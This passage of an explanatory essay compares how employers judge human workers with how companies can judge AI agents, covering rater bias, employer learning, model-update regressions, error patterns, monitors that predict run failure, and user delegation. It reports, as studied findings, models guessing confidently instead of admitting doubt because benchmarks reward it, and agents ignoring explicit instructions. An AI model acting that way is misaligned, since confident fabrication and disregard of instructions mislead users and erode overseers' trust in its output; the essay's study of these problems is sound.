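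Some of the disagreement between supervisors may reflect real differences in how an employee performs across tasks. If she is good with clients and bad at logistics, a supervisor who mainly sees her with clients should rate her higher than one who sees her organising deliveries. Jackson and colleagues estimated how much this could matter using exercises in which assessors watch candidates do different kinds of work. When they counted a similar share of the disagreement as real information, their measure of the ratings' dependability rose from 0.50 to as much as 0.69 in one sample, and from 0.49 to 0.66 in another. Both higher figures are still below the usual standard for a good measure.

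### One impression under every heading

In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike found that raters couldn't judge a person's qualities independently of each other, so he doubted that an appraisal form with separate headings would reveal an employee's skill profile. Psychologists call this a halo effect, because one general impression influences every rating. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an old textbook, reports that one judge's scores for the intelligence and physique of 137 aviation cadets had a correlation of 0.51.

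People who are good at one part of a job tend to be good at the rest, though less consistently than their ratings suggest. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, combined 90 years of studies and estimated that halo inflates the correlations between headings on a rating form by 33% when supervisors do the rating and 63% when colleagues do. A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.8 in supervisors' ratings. After they corrected for halo and other errors, a single general factor still accounted for 60% of the variance.

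The headings on a rating form add very little in practice. In Jackson and colleagues' two samples of British managers, differences between headings explained between 1% and 11% of the variance in supervisors' ratings. The general impression explained at least 27%, and the raters themselves at least 49%. The researchers suggest that busy managers may give similar marks under every heading.

Judging all of an employee's work from one kind of task does limited harm when the employee is about equally good at each kind. It would be a poor way to assess an uneven AI agent, since a supervisor impressed by its work on contracts could easily overrate its work on accounts. A company would learn more by counting the agent's mistakes on each kind of task.

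### How long employers take to find out

Pay also reflects what employers believe about their staff. Economists have used an American survey in which young people took an aptitude test whose results their employers didn't see. If employers gradually discover ability, pay should follow the test scores more closely as careers go on, and Farber and Gibbons (1991) found evidence of this in *Learning and Wage Dynamics*. Altonji and Pierret (2001), in *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, predicted that pay should also come to depend less on schooling, which employers can see from the start. Among young men, they found that the effect of test scores on pay rose with experience and the effect of schooling fell.

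Lange (2007), in *The Speed of Employer Learning*, estimated that employers' initial errors about workers fall by half within three years. Under the model that Ablay and Lange (2022), in *Approaches to Learn about Employer Learning*, set out, the share of the initial error that remains after t years is

h / (h + t)

where h is the time it takes to halve the error. With h at three years, a quarter of the error remains after nine years, and a six-month probation removes only about 14% of it. Probation can still expose someone who is hopeless at the job, but it leaves most of the finer differences between workers undiscovered.

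The speed is quite uncertain. Using the hidden test scores, Ablay and Lange put h at about three years for Americans born between 1957 and 1964, and about eight for those born in the early 1980s. Norwegian data give about one year or seven, depending on whether researchers use schooling or test scores. All these studies treat ability as a single number, so they don't show how long an employer takes to find a particular weakness. That could take days for a task that comes up every morning, or years for a rare one.

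Other employers learn even less about a worker. The economist Lisa Kahn estimates that outside firms reduce their errors in judging a worker by about a third as much as the worker's current employer does over the same period. Companies using the same AI model could avoid this gap by sharing their records of its failures, although the model may behave differently with another company's instructions and tools.

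### When good sellers become managers

Employers also have to decide whether success at one job qualifies someone for another. In 1969 a satirical book proposed the Peter Principle, that employees are promoted until they reach a job they can't do. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) tested the idea on 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms, 1,553 of whom became managers between 2005 and 2011.

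Doubling a worker's sales raised her monthly chance of promotion by 32%. The researchers judged the new managers by how their subordinates' sales changed when they switched managers. A manager who had sold twice as much before her promotion lowered each subordinate's sales by 6.1%, though this estimate is imprecise.

That comparison alone doesn't show that firms promote the wrong people. Weak sellers who win promotion probably have other strengths, so they aren't typical of weak sellers. Benson and colleagues looked at borderline cases, people who became managers only because their firm was promoting unusually many workers at the time. Among these, too, the stronger sellers made worse managers. The researchers calculate that promoting people for their predicted ability to manage would have raised the quality of managers by 30%. One useful predictor was how often a worker had shared sales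 with colleagues.

Some firms probably promote their best sellers because they mistake skill at selling for skill at managing. Others may know that these sellers will manage badly, but promote them anyway because the prospect of promotion makes everyone sell harder. Firms put less weight on sales in promotions when managers had larger teams, which suggests that they were considering the harm a bad manager could do.

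That defence doesn't apply to agents, because giving one agent more authority as a reward won't make others work harder. A company that lets an agent approve refunds because the agent writes good replies about refunds takes the same risk as the sales firms, without the benefit to motivation.

### Testing an agent instead of reviewing it

Human Resources Director's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (2026) reports that more companies are putting agents on the organisation chart. But a company can test an agent in a way it can't test an employee, by giving it the same complaint 1,000 times with no memory of earlier attempts. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, the margin of error is about two percentage points. If a supervisor sees an employee succeed at the same rate on 20 similar complaints, the margin is about 13 points, and the employee may improve or get bored along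 the way.

Where software can check an agent's results, the supervisor's leniency and halo effects disappear. If a second model grades the work, however, that model could have biases of its own.

Agents are harder to correct than employees. An employee reprimanded for refunding the wrong customer will usually remember it. An agent normally starts its next task with the same underlying model, so the correction lasts only if someone adds it to the agent's instructions or stored notes. Even that may fail, because many of the Reddit complaints about delegation were about agents ignoring explicit instructions.

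### When an update replaces the worker

An employee's record is useful because she will probably work in much the same way next month, but an agent may work differently after a model update. Suppose an agent can do 80 of the 100 tasks in a job, and its user delegates only those 80. A new version can do 90, including all 20 that the old version failed, but it fails 10 that the old version could do. The success rate on the delegated work then falls from 100% to 87.5%, so although the new version is better overall, it is worse for this user until she changes what she delegates.

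Researchers call such losses negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examines them on multiple-choice and mathematics questions and finds no universal predictor. Retesting is therefore still the surest way to find the affected tasks.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) looks for the same problem in models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Many companies install a new version just by changing the model's name in their software, assuming it will do everything the old one did. The study found that newer versions got some judgements wrong that older ones had got right, although these losses became rarer as model families matured. One of the two prompts caused many more losses than the other in nearly every family. Switching back after a successful upgrade is also risky,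 because it could lose many more correct judgements than the upgrade did.

Agents can also get worse without an announced update, so Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, from the Princeton project on reliability, recommends repeating tests at regular intervals. Companies need to learn about agents faster than they learn about people. If a company took three years to halve the error in its initial assessment of an agent, it would remove only a tenth of that error in the four months between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

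### What companies check after deployment

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 interviews with teams that had deployed agents. It found that teams made agents reliable mainly through the design of the surrounding system, with little help from better algorithms. This is closer to assigning an employee work she does well than to training her in work she does badly.

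Companies have less guidance on how to judge an agent once it is in use. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (2025) argues that standard tests of agents measure technical competence but rarely how well agents fit into people's work or how they perform over time. Commercial monitoring software fills part of the gap. According to *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), it records what an agent did, how long it took, what it cost and how a grader scored the result, and increasingly how much each person uses the agent.

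Employees can stop using an agent that passes every test, and usage data will show the drop but not the reason. If the agent is uneven, they could easily stop using it for the few tasks it does badly while total usage stays high. Managers who track usage by task and ask employees why they stopped may find weaknesses that the tests missed.

### Jobs built around people

One argument holds that comparing agents with employees favours the employees. Today's jobs consist largely of tasks that people can do reliably. Where people were unreliable, employers added tools and safeguards that made human mistakes less harmful, as factories did over many decades. Few employers have yet done the same for agents' mistakes, so an agent that takes over a person's job works with safeguards designed for human mistakes.

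Sceptics reply that people can become reliable at almost anything they practise, so the choice of tasks can't explain the whole difference. The argument also doesn't excuse an agent's failures in a job as it now stands, because customers suffer from the mistakes whether or not the job suited the agent. It is a better argument for changing the job. For example, an office could have ordinary software convert foreign invoices before the agent sees them, which would remove the one task that the bookkeeper's uneven agent always gets wrong.

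## Are AI errors harder to predict than human errors?

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that AI needs new safeguards because its mistakes are weirder than human ones, even where they are no more frequent or serious. Safeguards against human mistakes work because people know from long experience how other people go wrong. For example, casinos rotate dealers because people who do one task for too long make mistakes, and hospital staff write on the limb that needs surgery and count the instruments in case one is still inside the patient.

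One account describes human mistakes as fairly orderly. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, will do worse when tired, and will often admit they don't know calculus. A language model's mistakes, by the same account, occur at seemingly random times, don't cluster by topic, and are stated as confidently as its correct answers.

These claims concern different kinds of predictability, and a worker can have one without the others:

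1. The task may show where errors will fall.
2. One run may show whether the next will succeed.
3. The worker's confidence may show that something is wrong.
4. Past errors may show what kind of error to expect.

If a bookkeeper's agent is reliable on some tasks but fails on every foreign invoice, she can predict its errors once she has noticed the pattern. But if it reports every result with the same confidence, she gets no warning of the first error.

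### How engineers predict human slips

Engineers in nuclear power and other hazardous industries use human reliability analysis to estimate how often people will make mistakes. HEART, a widely used method that Jeremy Williams introduced in Britain in the 1980s, starts with a typical error rate for each of several general kinds of task. The rate for following a procedure with some checking is three errors in 1,000 attempts.

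The analyst then multiplies this rate for every condition that makes mistakes more likely. A shortage of time can multiply it by up to 11, and inexperience by up to 3. If a condition applies only in part, the multiplier is

1 + a(m − 1)

where m is the maximum and a is the share of the full effect that the analyst thinks applies. Suppose an operator is under 40% of the worst time pressure and is half as inexperienced as a complete novice. The multipliers are 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5 and 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the estimated error rate is 0.003 × 5 × 2, or 3%.

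Such estimates are rough. When Barry Kirwan tested HEART and two similar methods in the 1990s, about 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true rate. They also can't be used to predict which of the next hundred attempts will go wrong. They are still very useful because the same conditions affect nearly everyone. A plant can use the table for an operator it hired yesterday, because time pressure will affect her much as it affected her predecessor.

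### Where the errors fall

In 2024, Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models did better on tasks that people found easier. But they found errors at every level of difficulty, so users couldn't pick out a safe set of easy tasks. Those models are now obsolete. Later studies suggest that AI errors cluster, though often around features that people wouldn't think to look for.

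Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, gave GPT-4o 3,968 questions from a Japanese quiz game. It got 3.4% wrong when the answer had its own Wikipedia article and 12.7% wrong when the answer had no entry. Human players did almost equally well on both kinds of question, getting 41.9% and 40.5% right. Their scores were much lower than GPT-4o's partly because they could buzz in before the end of the question. The pattern in GPT-4o's errors is strong, but it is little help to someone asking a question, who would need to know the answer to check whether it has an article.

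The fullest recent test is *Humanity's First Exam*, in which Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 simple prompts, such as counting objects, sorting a list or reading distorted text. The prompts come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details like names, clause order or picture layout but keep the logic and difficulty the same. Each model attempted every prompt six times, without tools.

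The models' errors had clear patterns. Misreading an image caused 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the prompts included an image. Hidden or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, often caused errors. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a riddle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that the researchers had changed.

Some of these patterns would fit into a table like HEART's. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, the share of mathematical and symbolic families in which it made at least one mistake rose from 2.5% to 44.9%. On vision, the share barely changed, from 30.1% to 33.2%. But an engineer would have to make a new table for every model. Less reasoning did not measurably lower Gemini 4 Neon's overall score. The effect of images also varies widely between models. When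 every run in a family had to succeed, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 8 percentage points lower on prompts with images than on those without, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46 points lower.

How hard people found a task was a poor guide to where the models failed. People were least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic prompts (76%) and most accurate on vision (84%), whereas the models did best on mathematics (98%) and worst on vision (83%). Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, meaning that models tended to be less accurate in the categories where people were more accurate.

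The way the researchers chose the prompts may exaggerate this reversal. They kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. In categories where models are strong, such as logical deduction, a prompt probably has to be unusually intricate to make one fail, while an easy prompt is enough where models are weak. Intricate prompts are harder for people too, so the filter alone could make people look worse wherever models are good.

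*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared people with two open-weight models on 400 puzzles that had not been selected to make these models fail. The models tended to do better on puzzles that more people solved, but the relationship was weak, with a correlation of 0.30 to 0.34. Human difficulty is therefore probably a weak guide to AI difficulty in general, and may be a misleading one on tasks that involve pictures.

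*Humanity's First Exam* also doesn't show that people are more dependable. Single human raters got 90.8% of the original prompts right, while GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of all the prompts right. The human score is also inflated, because the researchers had dropped every prompt that fewer than three of four raters solved. On all 315 candidate prompts, people scored 80.3%. The study didn't test people on the variants or on repeated prompts. If someone got each prompt right 90.8% of the time and her mistakes were independent, she would get all four prompts in a family right only 68% of the time, even without repeating any of them.

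Software can predict where an agent will fail better than people can. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites a predictor that assesses programming tasks before the agent starts. Its discrimination was 0.84 on new tasks, where guessing would give 0.5. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* cites a test in which people did only slightly better than chance at predicting GPT-4's results. Schneier and Sanders were therefore right that AI errors look random to people, but the errors are less random than they look.

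### From one run to the next

If a model gets a prompt right once, will it get it right again? Kelly and colleagues' results imply these answers for four of their models:

| Model | Single attempts right | After a success, chance that the next three succeed | After a failure, chance that the next three fail | Families with all 16 attempts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 99.7% | 95% | 92.4% |
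| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 98% | 68% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 98% | 71% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 77% | 52% | 18.6% |

When a prompt is repeated, the best model is highly predictable, whether it succeeded or failed the first time. The weakest model is much more erratic.

The last column counts a family as a success only if the model gets all four prompts right four times each. GPT-6.2 Astra gets 97.5% of individual prompts right four times in a row and passes 92.4% of families. That is much closer to the roughly 90.4% (0.975⁴) expected if failures affected prompts independently than to the 97.5% expected if they always affected whole families. Among the top twelve models, most families with any failure had failures on exactly one prompt, and the model solved the other three on all six runs.

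A model that fails one prompt is more likely to fail its variants, but not by enough for the first failure to be a reliable warning. The correlation within families of prompt variants was between 0.09 and 0.20 for the top twelve models. At those correlations, a model that fails 5% of prompts would fail roughly 14% to 24% of the variants of a prompt it had failed. A user who sees a model miscount the mugs in one picture should be more careful with the next picture, but the model will still probably count that one correctly.

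Rewording a question may be a better check than running the same prompt again. Schneier and Sanders propose asking a model the same question several times in slightly different ways and combining the answers. Repeated questions would annoy a person, but that isn't a problem with a model. If one wording triggers an error and the others don't, the wrong answer will differ from the rest. *Humanity's First Exam* doesn't test this method directly, because changing a prompt's details sometimes changes the correct answer.

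People are also sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026), participants read short scenes and chose the more likely outcome. In one scene, coffee is on the table and someone turns on the stove, and 79% correctly answered that the coffee gets colder. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% answered correctly. So even with people, an employer can be wrong to assume that success on one problem will carry over to the same problem in different words. Participants also tended to repeat their errors. When 70 people saw some of the questions again later in the session, they were 3.8 times as likely to get a question wrong if they had gotten it wrong the first time.

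### Watching an agent at work

An agent's run may last for hours, so it would be useful to know partway through whether it is likely to fail. Reported discrimination scores for several monitoring systems range from 0.85 to 0.94, but Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues show that these scores can come almost entirely from recognising hard tasks.

In one example, an agent solved one programming task nine times out of ten and another only once. Suppose a monitor ignores what the agent is doing and gives every run of the first task a 10% risk of failure and every run of the second a 90% risk. Its discrimination over the 20 runs is 0.90. Within either task it is exactly 0.5, because all ten runs have the same score and its scores therefore don't separate the failures from the successes.

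When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only runs of the same task by the same model, monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 early in the run. Reading the model's internal activity instead of its visible actions didn't help much. In their simulations, stopping doubtful runs early was worthwhile only when monitors scored at least about 0.84 to 0.93. In one dataset, the score rose to 0.65 after twenty turns, but by then much of the money has been spent. That dataset came from old and fairly weak models, and the signal was generally stronger for weaker agents.

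In another dataset, covering 17 models, an agent's results on its other attempts at a task predicted the result of the current attempt with a discrimination of 0.89. The complete record of the current attempt predicted it less well, at 0.73, and combining the two gave 0.92. A company would therefore learn more from a log of past results by task than from watching each run.

### Systematic and random error

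*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's errors into a systematic part, which repeats from run to run, and a random part. The researchers ran each question at least 30 times on models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. The random share was larger on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, and even among runs of the same question, it was larger in the longer ones. In bigger models, the random share was smaller on easy questions but the same or larger on the hardest ones.

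On programming tasks, their measure has a simple meaning. Suppose an agent's code passes a particular test with probability p. Its total error on the test is 1 − p, which divides into

- a systematic part, (1 − p)²
- a random part, p(1 − p)

The random share is the second part divided by the total, which equals p. Over many tests, it is roughly the chance that a test that failed on one run would pass on another. On this reading, failures after long work are more often worth retrying, provided the user can tell which attempt succeeded.

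The random share is a poor measure of how consistent an agent is. An agent that passes a test 90% of the time has a random share of 0.9, and one that passes 10% of the time has a random share of 0.1, although the two are equally consistent. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) also finds cases where the measure contradicts intuition, and reports that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend with model size on the same data.

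Graham and colleagues tested models on 175 short, clear questions, each of which either had high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They asked each model every question 20 times and counted how many incompatible positions it took. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, and on 71% to 94% of questions, depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible. The method counts only glaring contradictions, and a model that was consistently wrong would also score well. But the result makes it hard to argue that strong models answer simple questions erratically. For long tasks, Hägele and colleagues' evidence is still more relevant.

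### Why models guess instead of admitting doubt

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Someone who asked only once would have had no sign that the answer was wrong.

Part of the explanation is the text models learn from. Models can learn spelling from repeated patterns, but no pattern connects a person's name with their birthday. Kalai and colleagues show that after the first stage of training, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appears exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

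Later training could teach a model to decline these questions, but most tests discourage this by giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while admitting doubt earns none. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists prominent benchmarks scored this way, including GPQA for science and SWE-bench for programming. *Humanity's First Exam* doesn't reward admitting doubt either.

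Kalai and colleagues would subtract points for wrong answers and state the rule in the question. If the model should answer only when it is more than t confident, the penalty for a wrong answer should be t/(1 − t). An answer with probability p of being right then earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is above zero only when p is above t. For a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, for 75% it is 3 points, and for 90% it is 9. This is the break-even rule for delegation turned around, with the penalty in the place of the stakes.

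Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first leaves the remaining 30 blank, while the second guesses and gets six of them right. The second model scores higher under the usual right-or-wrong grading, 76 points to 70, so a developer who chooses by that score will pick it. If each wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the second model's 24 wrong answers reduce its score to 4, while the first model still scores 70.

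Test incentives probably aren't the whole cause. Human raters who reward confident answers push models in the same direction, and a model can decline the right questions only if something in it separates good answers from bad ones. Tests have also been slow to change. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note that the problem persists even in state-of-the-art models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version *Nature* published in May.

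Developers can also reward honest confidence directly. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model to state a confidence p with each answer, and gives it a reward of

v − (p − v)²

where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with 90% confidence earns −0.81, while a wrong answer with 10% confidence earns −0.01. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the real chance of being right. The user can then set her own threshold and ignore answers below it.

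Without the first term, v, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrong and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models trained with badly designed rewards were less accurate than models trained for accuracy alone, mostly on harder questions.

Stated confidence may not be the best signal of whether a model will fail. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) had models rate themselves in several ways on 38 tasks. For most kinds of task, especially those that need complex reasoning, a model's rating of how much effort the task took predicted failure better than its confidence did. Doubts in the text of an answer are harder to interpret. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures that the researchers examined, compared with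 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers didn't count hedges in correct answers, so these figures don't show whether models hedge more often when they are wrong.

Schneier and Sanders's claim that models are just as confident when they are wrong is too strong, because confidence contains some information about errors, though it often doesn't show which tasks went wrong. Human confidence is also less helpful than they suggest. When Kelly and colleagues asked about an event that never happened, three of four human raters named a real treaty instead of saying that the event hadn't happened. Studdiford and Lupyan's participants sometimes defended their wrong answers. A colleague's confidence is still easier to interpret, because people can usually tell whether they have ever learnt a subject such as calculus.

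### What kind of mistake to expect

Knowing what kind of mistake a worker is likely to make helps a reviewer look for it, even if nobody can predict when it will happen. The best evidence that people and machines make similar kinds of mistake comes from LeGris and colleagues, who used a set of puzzles called ARC. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

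For each puzzle, LeGris and colleagues had a short computer program that applied the correct rule. For each wrong answer, they asked a language model to change a few lines of the program so that it would produce exactly that answer, then ran the altered program to check. After they excluded trivial errors such as misclicks, the altered programs reproduced 49% of people's wrong answers and 52% to 63% of the two AI models' wrong answers, depending on the model and how much it reasoned.

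The most common mistake for both people and models was to choose the right action but base it on the wrong feature. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the odd shape red and the others blue. In the first two examples, the odd shape is also the one furthest to the right, and many people coloured the rightmost shape red. Such mistakes made up 45% of the human errors that the method could reproduce, and between 43% and 64% of the machine errors. People and models also tended to apply rules that were simpler than the correct one.

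Testing a rule on all the examples before using it would expose almost all the errors that the researchers could reproduce, whether a person or an AI model made them. Only 1.7% of the reproduced human errors came from a rule that fitted every example the person had seen. For the AI models, the figure was 3% in the weakest configuration and 6.7% in the strongest.

The study is limited evidence of predictability because the researchers didn't predict any answer in advance. They saw each wrong answer first, then had 15 attempts to find a program that explained it. About half the errors also remain unexplained, and those could well be the weird ones.

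Older evidence on multiple-choice questions is similar. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared small and medium-sized models with students on 3,202 four-option questions. When a model was wrong, it chose the students' most popular wrong answer between 49% and 59% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong answers would select that answer a third of the time.

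Stronger models may make errors that are less like people's. Studdiford and Lupyan tested 142 people and 46 models on everyday scenes like the one with the stove. A small Google model, chosen because it matched people best, tended to do badly on the same categories of question as people did (correlation 0.89). It was right 61% of the time, compared with 71% for people. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, but their results resembled people's less because they avoided mistakes that people often made.

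As models stop making the errors that people make, the errors that remain will increasingly be ones that people don't expect, which is a problem for anyone who relies on safeguards designed for human mistakes. LeGris and colleagues' results are partial evidence against this prediction. A classifier could hardly tell human errors from those of the models that were more accurate than people. But the comparison covered only puzzles that both people and models had failed, so it left out the puzzles that people solved and models didn't.

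The remaining mistakes may also be hard to spot. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 40% of the failures examined were near misses, in which the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Of the 303 counting errors, 173 were near misses. If a room holds twelve boxes, a reviewer would notice if an agent reported 400, but she would have to count the boxes to notice that it had reported eleven.

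## Can users learn where an agent fails?

AI errors follow patterns that software can partly predict but people have trouble seeing. Yet people decide what to delegate, usually after watching an agent do a few other tasks. For example, a bookkeeper who sees her agent reconcile a difficult account will probably trust it with an invoice. Whether delegation succeeds depends on how accurate such inferences are, and on whether practice or teaching improves them.

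### What people infer from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" for how people judge a model's chance of getting one question right after seeing whether it got a different question right.

To measure it, the researchers asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them a model's answer to another question and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles, and the survey collected 18,972 judgements.

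People didn't revise their estimates for most random pairs of questions, so the researchers concentrated on pairs likely to prompt a revision. A small language model trained on the judgements could predict whether a person would revise, with a discrimination of 0.81. People therefore generalise in fairly regular ways. The trained model predicts that they revise more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

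### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn before multivariable. The second model is at least as good on every question, but a user who has seen it solve multivariable problems may give it all her mathematics, while she gives the first model only arithmetic. If she has equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, the first model gets everything she gives it right and the second gets a third wrong.

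Whether this leaves her worse off depends on the stakes. Suppose she has one question of each kind, and she gains 1 from each correct answer and loses s from each mistake. She gains 1 with the first model and 2 − s with the second, so the second is better when s is below 1. At s = 9, she loses 7 with the second model but still gains 1 with the first, because the first model's limits are easy to see.

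The researchers then tested eight real models by comparing what people would expect of each with what it got right. They gave wrong answers more weight as the stakes rose. Each weight corresponds to a user who delegates only above a certain level of confidence, by the same formula as the break-even rule. Higher scores mean that expectations fitted the model better:

| Model | Delegates above 50% | Above 90% | Above 95% | Above 99% |
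|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at 50% and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can create false confidence, which matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

The differences at 99% are small, though, and easy to misread. At that weight, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the wrong answers, averaged over those answers, so having fewer wrong answers doesn't improve a model's score. If GPT-4 got 20 questions in 100 wrong and Alpaca got 60 wrong, and people delegated a little over 60% of the wrong ones in both cases, they would delegate about three times as many questions that Alpaca got wrong. The result therefore shows that people were slightly worse at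 telling which questions GPT-4 would get wrong, but not that GPT-4 would do more harm.

All eight models are now obsolete, and nobody appears to have repeated the measurement with recent ones. The scores also rely on the trained model's estimates of people's beliefs. The people surveyed had seen only one answer from a model they couldn't identify, while someone who has used the same agent for a year has much more evidence to judge it by.

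### Expecting AI to find the same things hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that one reason people misjudge AI is that they assume whatever is hard for a person is also hard for a machine.

The researchers used 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from international school tests. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% right and did about equally well on problems people found easy and problems they found hard. The researchers then paid 911 people to estimate ChatGPT's chance of solving various problems, and another 222 to estimate a random person's chance.

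On average, people expected ChatGPT to be right 80% of the time, which was almost exactly correct. But they misjudged how its accuracy varied with difficulty, expecting about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest.

Participants next saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on another problem and revised one of their estimates. A failure on a typical easy problem lowered their expectations about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a typical hard one, according to the researchers' regression. The gap was larger for successes, with a hard success raising expectations about 13 points more than an easy one. Lowering expectations more after an easy failure is sensible with people, because an accountant who can't add is probably a bad accountant. But ChatGPT's easy failures were no more informative than its hard ones.

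The same habit can put people off a good product. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Half saw mistakes that a person might make, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. The others saw stranger mistakes, such as an answer about baby food. Other parents had rated both kinds of answer equally useless. Trust fell 75% more after the strange mistakes, and 39% of participants in that group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% in the other group. In the same two groups, 1.3% and 3.3% went on to use Dewey, but these are only about six and fifteen people.

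More observations help, but less than one might hope. In another experiment, participants delegated 60 math problems one at a time to either a person or an AI, and saw each result. Half were grade-school problems, which people solved 78% of the time, and half were high-school problems, which people solved 23% of the time. The AI solved 66% of each kind. Participants then had to choose whether a person or the AI would do each kind from then on.

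| Final choice | Success rate it implies |
|---|---|
| AI for the hard problems, people for the easy ones | 72% |
| AI for everything | 66% |
| People for everything | 50.5% |

When the researchers presented the AI as "Morgan", with a friendly logo and text that appeared as if being typed, 55% of participants made the best choice and 34% gave the AI everything. When they presented it as a black box, the figures were 73% and 15%. Each group had fewer than 60 people. In an earlier and larger sample, the black box also reduced overuse but didn't make the best choice more common, apparently because many participants hadn't realised which problems people found harder.

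What people find difficult is sometimes a good guide to where models fail. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences, and they did better on the questions that human experts had rated as easier and more feasible to predict. An experiment that experts find hard to predict is probably hard for anyone. A user would need to know whether people and models find the same things difficult in her kind of work before relying on her own sense of difficulty.

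### The consultants of 2023

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, introduced the term "jagged frontier" and reports the best-known evidence on misjudged delegation. Its 2023 experiment involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it.

About half of the consultants worked on inventing and marketing a new shoe, a project with 18 parts that GPT-4 handled well. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the parts, worked 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated about 40% better.

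The other consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in. The researchers had designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet seemed to contain the answer, but notes from staff interviews changed how the figures should be read. Without AI, 84% of consultants got it right, compared with about 70% of those who used GPT-4 and only about 60% of those who had also had the introduction to it. Training people to use a tool well doesn't necessarily teach them when not to use it.

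The researchers chose this case for its difficulty, so the experiment can't show how often consultants would meet one like it. Each consultant saw only one kind of task, so no one had the chance to learn from failure. GPT-4 is long obsolete, and a late-2026 model would very likely read the interview notes correctly.

But users now also see less of the work. The consultants had GPT-4's suggestions in front of them and wrote the answer themselves. An Anthropic analysis cited in *Babysitting AI Agents* found that the share of interactions in which users handed a whole task to the company's coding agent rose from 27% to 39% between January and August 2025. Failures now also occur under conditions that a short trial won't reproduce. When Laban and colleagues had models edit documents repeatedly, the damage grew with document length and the number of irrelevant files alongside the document. Someone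 who tries an agent on a two-page memo will therefore expect too much of it on a long report.

### Using an agent too little or too much

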